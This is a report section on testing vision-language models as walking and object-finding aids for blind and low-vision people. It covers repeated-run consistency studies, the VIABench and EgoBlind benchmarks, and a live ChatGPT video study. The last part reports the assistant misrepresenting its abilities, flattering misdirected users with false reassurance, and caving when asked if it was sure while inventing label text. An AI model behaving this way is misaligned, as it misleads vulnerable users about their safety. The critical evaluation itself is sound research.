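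## Testing help with walking and finding things

A person walking towards a kerb has only a second or two to use an answer, so a late answer is as useless as a wrong one, whereas a person asking what is in a tin can take a second photograph if the first answer seems odd. Help with movement must also give direction and distance from where the person stands, stay consistent while the scene is unchanged, and warn of hazards the person doesn't know to ask about. Most of the tests described so far send a model one picture and one question, once, so they check few of these requirements.

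### One scene, a hundred answers

In *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently six models answer by asking them the same question about the same photograph 100 times. They took 150 photographs of chairs, benches and sofas from fixed camera positions, changing details such as the number of chairs or the position of an obstacle, and used some of them for the tests. The models were GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two small open models, LLaVA-1.6 and LLaVA-OneVision. All date from 2023 or 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026, but the method could be used to test any model.

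The models had to count the chairs in eight photographs, each showing one to six, and name the closer of two chairs in eight more. In another five, they had to say whether any seat was free, with the hint that a coat, bag or laptop means a seat is taken.

A model's published accuracy on each photograph also shows how often it contradicted itself. If a model is right with probability p, the chance that one of two runs is right and the other wrong is 2p(1 − p), which is highest, at 50%, when p is 50%. The last column gives the average of this chance over the eight photographs of two chairs.

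| Model | Counting chairs | Closer chair | Free seat | Two runs disagree on closer chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 100% | 80% | under 1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 76% | 78% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4V | 58% | 78% | 40% | 19% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 67% | 63% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 44% | 62% | 22% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 57% | 20% | 20% |

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. In 100 runs on each photograph, Claude always counted two chairs in a photograph of three and four in a photograph of five. It always counted correctly in the other six photographs. A user who asked again to check would have heard the same wrong number, so testers need to measure accuracy for each scene as well as agreement between runs.

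Some errors depended on which side of the picture the closer chair was on. When the researchers mirrored one photograph of two matching chairs, GPT-4V's accuracy fell from 97% to 61%. Mirroring another raised it from 13% to 81%. With both photographs, GPT-4V did better when the closer chair was on the left, while Gemini did better when it was on the right. When the chairs had different colours, the models, including GPT-4o, often gave correct answers that were of little use to a blind person, because they identified the closer chair by its colour instead of its position.

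The free-seat scores show the bias towards "yes" described in the section on recognition. Only one of the five photographs had a free seat, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 20%. Claude scored exactly 20%, and the two LLaVA models scored barely above it. GPT-4o recognised a seat taken by a laptop and backpack 95% of the time in one arrangement and 7% of the time in another.

Image size could also reverse an answer. When Li and colleagues shrank the photographs to 150 by 200 pixels, Claude went from always wrong to always right about one of the coats, and from always right to always wrong about one group of three chairs. An app that shrinks pictures to save time could therefore fail on scenes that the model got right in testing.

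### Guiding someone to a chair

Li and colleagues then asked five of the models to direct a blind person to a free seat in 13 classroom and office scenes. They wrote three requests for each scene and ran each request ten times, which gave 390 answers per model. Two graduate students judged whether each answer led to the right destination, gave a good route and warned about obstacles. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.83.

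| Model | Destination | Route | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 92% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% | 87% | 82% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 66% | 67% | 74% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 40% | 38% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30% | 13% | 64% |

A walker needs all three to be right in the same answer, and the table does not show how often that happened. For GPT-4o, the share of answers with all three right must be between 57% (if no answer had more than one error) and 81% (if the errors overlapped as much as possible). For Claude, it must be between 54% and 82%.

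The obstacle scores may also be too high. In one example, Claude's directions were to walk eight steps straight ahead to a chair, with no mention of a table in between. The answer failed on destination but passed on obstacles because it included no made-up ones, even though omitting a real obstacle is more dangerous for someone walking than inventing one.

The study used still photographs of tidy indoor and outdoor scenes, with none of the blur, changing light or moving people of a real walk. Li and colleagues chose this set-up so they could trace each failure to a particular change in the scene. They think the results may not carry over directly to real streets.

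### Small error rates over many decisions

A model that warns correctly 84% of the time sounds fairly good, but a walk involves many decisions. If each one goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in n decisions is

1 − (1 − e)^n

| Error rate per decision | 10 decisions | 100 decisions | 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% (GPT-4o on obstacles) | 83% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
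| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To have a 95% chance of making 100 decisions without an error, a model needs an error rate of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. A tester would need nearly 6,000 trials without a failure to establish that. GPT-4o made no errors in 100 runs on some photographs, which shows only that its error rate on those photographs is probably below 3%.

Real errors are not independent, so some users bear more of the risk than others. Claude averaged 75% on counting because it was always right on six photographs and always wrong on two. A person whose daily route included a scene like those two would get a wrong answer every day, while someone on another route might never get one. A model that failed at random on a quarter of all attempts would have the same average, but its errors would be spread across all users.

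An average also gives every mistake the same weight. A miscount of chairs is usually harmless, and a cane will find many of the obstacles that a model misses. An injury is therefore much less likely than a mistake, but its likelihood depends on which mistakes occur, so a test of walking guidance should report missed hazards separately from harmless mistakes.

### Warnings that nobody asked for

Chat models normally respond only when prompted. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can watch a video and give warnings when needed, without being asked. It has 761 videos totalling 47 hours. Blind and low-vision people filmed 530 of them and posted them on sites such as YouTube and Bilibili. Sighted annotators filmed the other 231, imitating the way blind people film, because real examples of step-by-step guidance were scarce.

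In the main task, the annotators marked the period in which each warning would be useful. For an obstacle, this period starts when the person should first hear about it and ends when it is too late to avoid it or the obstacle has gone. A hazard usually counts once it is within about two metres ahead and half a metre to either side. A green light across a distant junction does not count, because it may be red by the time the person arrives. The warnings cover 21 situations, including kerbs, escalators and a hand over the lens.

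The score for unprompted warnings reflects both whether the model reacted during the right period and how well its words matched the annotators' warning. The benchmark also has ordinary questions about the video and a task where the model guides the user through several steps. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Model | Unprompted warnings | Answers to questions | Step-by-step guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
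| GPT-5 | 21.9 | 62.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.3 | 58.8 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 56.6 | 43.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 18.5 | 39.5 | 20.1 |
| LiveCC | 3.1 | 37.1 | 22.0 |

Every model did far worse at warning than at answering. InternVL3.5-8B, the best open model on warnings, reacted during the right period for 43% of the events. When the researchers gave it the right moment, its descriptions scored about 44 out of 100. Multiplying these figures gives about 19, close to its warning score of 18.5. Both noticing events and describing them therefore need to improve.

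LiveCC, a model built to comment on live video, reacted in time to 75.8% of events but scored only 3.1, because it narrated whatever was in view. The published formulas do not penalize warnings given when there is no hazard, so a model that spoke constantly would miss nothing, but its user would have to pick out the real warnings from all the talk. A better evaluation would also include false alarms per minute.

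Some of the low scores come from how the test was run. Liu and colleagues sent GPT-5 and the other commercial models one frame per second, each on its own, whereas the open models could use earlier frames. A single frame can't show that someone is drifting off course, and GPT-5 scored 16.0 on that kind of warning. The lack of earlier frames explains less of its 8.7 on pedestrian lights, because a single frame can show a light. GPT-5 also marked the answers, including its own, and judge models can favour their own answers, as the section on marking described.

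Slow responses would make real use harder still. With 32 frames as input on one graphics card, Qwen2.5-VL-7B took about 4.6 seconds to respond and InternVL3.5 about 15.5 seconds. At a walking pace of 1.2 metres per second, a person covers 5.5 metres in the first case and almost 19 in the second, so a warning about something two metres ahead would come too late. The timing score for these models leaves out this delay because it depends only on which video frame they flag.

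When models did answer, some answers assumed that the user could see. One person asked for help checking the time left on a washing machine. The open models answered that it was shown on the control panel. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the wrong number. GPT-5 correctly replied that the display was unreadable from that angle and explained how to move the camera. A true answer can also be unhelpful. Someone who asks whether there is tactile paving nearby wants to know where it is, so "yes" is not enough.

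### Questions asked on the move

In *EgoBlind*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected first-person videos by blind and low-vision people travelling, cooking and shopping, and tested 16 models on questions about them. The models could use only the video before each question, as a live assistant would. GPT-4o did best with 59.3%, while people scored 87.4%. The test set has 2,565 questions, so chance can't explain the 28-point gap.

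*VIABench* covers reading, safety, navigation, social situations, using tools and finding other help. No model was best at all six, and most were weak at safety warnings, navigation and social questions. They struggled to track how the direction of an object changes as the person turns. Many models, especially open ones, also accepted false assumptions in questions, and a blind person's question may easily contain one. In one example, a person standing on a fixed staircase asked why the escalator wasn't moving, and two open models suggested it was out of order.

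The questions reflect blind people's needs less directly than the videos do. Of the 5,311 questions, blind people asked 541 in the videos, and blind volunteers added about 300. GPT-4o drafted most of the rest, along with suggested answers. Sighted volunteers corrected the questions, and 111 blind volunteers rated about 1,500 of them for relevance. Each question has about three reference answers by different annotators, only one of whom could see GPT-4o's suggestion. Even so, GPT-4o may have scored slightly higher because it helped write the test.

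Other data sets cover related problems. *GuideDog*, a 2025 collection for guiding blind and low-vision people, uses single images, so it can't test timing. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VisAssist*, used videos filmed by visually impaired people and found that models could not tell missing information from a poor recording and then invented details, some of them hazardous. *PAVE* (2026) tries to improve the training data by rewriting reference answers so that they are brief, mention safety and give directions relative to the user.

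Better training data may improve the models' wording sooner than their judgment of distance. Even the best current models judged distance badly in the recognition tests, and an instruction such as "two steps forward" depends on judging it correctly.

### Eight people with live video

Live tests can show what happens when a person acts on a model's answer, which benchmarks on recorded video can't. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) studied eight blind or low-vision people using ChatGPT's voice mode with live video, which OpenAI had released in December 2024. In two-hour sessions, participants compared products, looked for an umbrella in a room, searched for a lift or stairs, and tried to reach a sheltered bench outdoors. Two researchers went with each participant to keep them safe. The study describes what happened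 in the sessions but did not measure success rates.

ChatGPT was useful when the scene stood still and the relevant part was in view. It correctly picked the chocolate bar with the most cocoa for one participant and told another to tilt a label away from the light. One woman with some sight couldn't see a building's glass doors, so ChatGPT told her to head for the bright area, and she found the entrance.

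ChatGPT did not give warnings or updates unless the user spoke first, even after saying it would. All eight participants tried to get continuous descriptions and failed. When participants asked whether it could describe things as they moved, it wrongly said it could. One participant turned a spice bottle all the way round while ChatGPT was supposed to say when the label came into view, but it stayed silent. One asked eighteen times whether ChatGPT could see an umbrella before finding it. The journal review mentioned in the previous section points to a wider problem of assistive tools failing to put safety first.

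The directions were mostly wrong or vague. ChatGPT told one person that there was a staircase behind her when there was none. It told another that a lift was behind a wooden door, and when she asked how it knew, it replied that it had assumed so from typical building layouts. It also failed to keep track of people's movements, sending one participant back to a part of the room she had already searched and telling another to turn around when she already had.

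ChatGPT's tone hid these failures. It said things like "You're almost there! Just a few steps forward" to people it had misdirected. One participant pointed out that someone might hear this just before stepping off an edge. ChatGPT also correctly identified two bottles as ruby grapefruit, but when the user asked whether it was sure, it changed its answer to peppermint citrus and claimed that this was printed on the label. Some participants said they would rather have no information than misleading information.

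The app displays a notice telling users not to rely on it for live navigation or for decisions that affect their health or safety. The notice disappeared quickly and screen readers could not read it, so blind users were less likely than others to know about it.

The participants used their own skills to make up for some of this. In the hallway they relied on their canes to detect obstacles and asked ChatGPT mainly about signs and lifts. In the room, where they felt their way along tables and walls by hand, they asked more often whether something was in the way. One participant combined ChatGPT's descriptions with the sounds around him and said that such tools would never replace ordinary mobility skills. Another said she didn't really trust it, because she would always put her safety above convenience.
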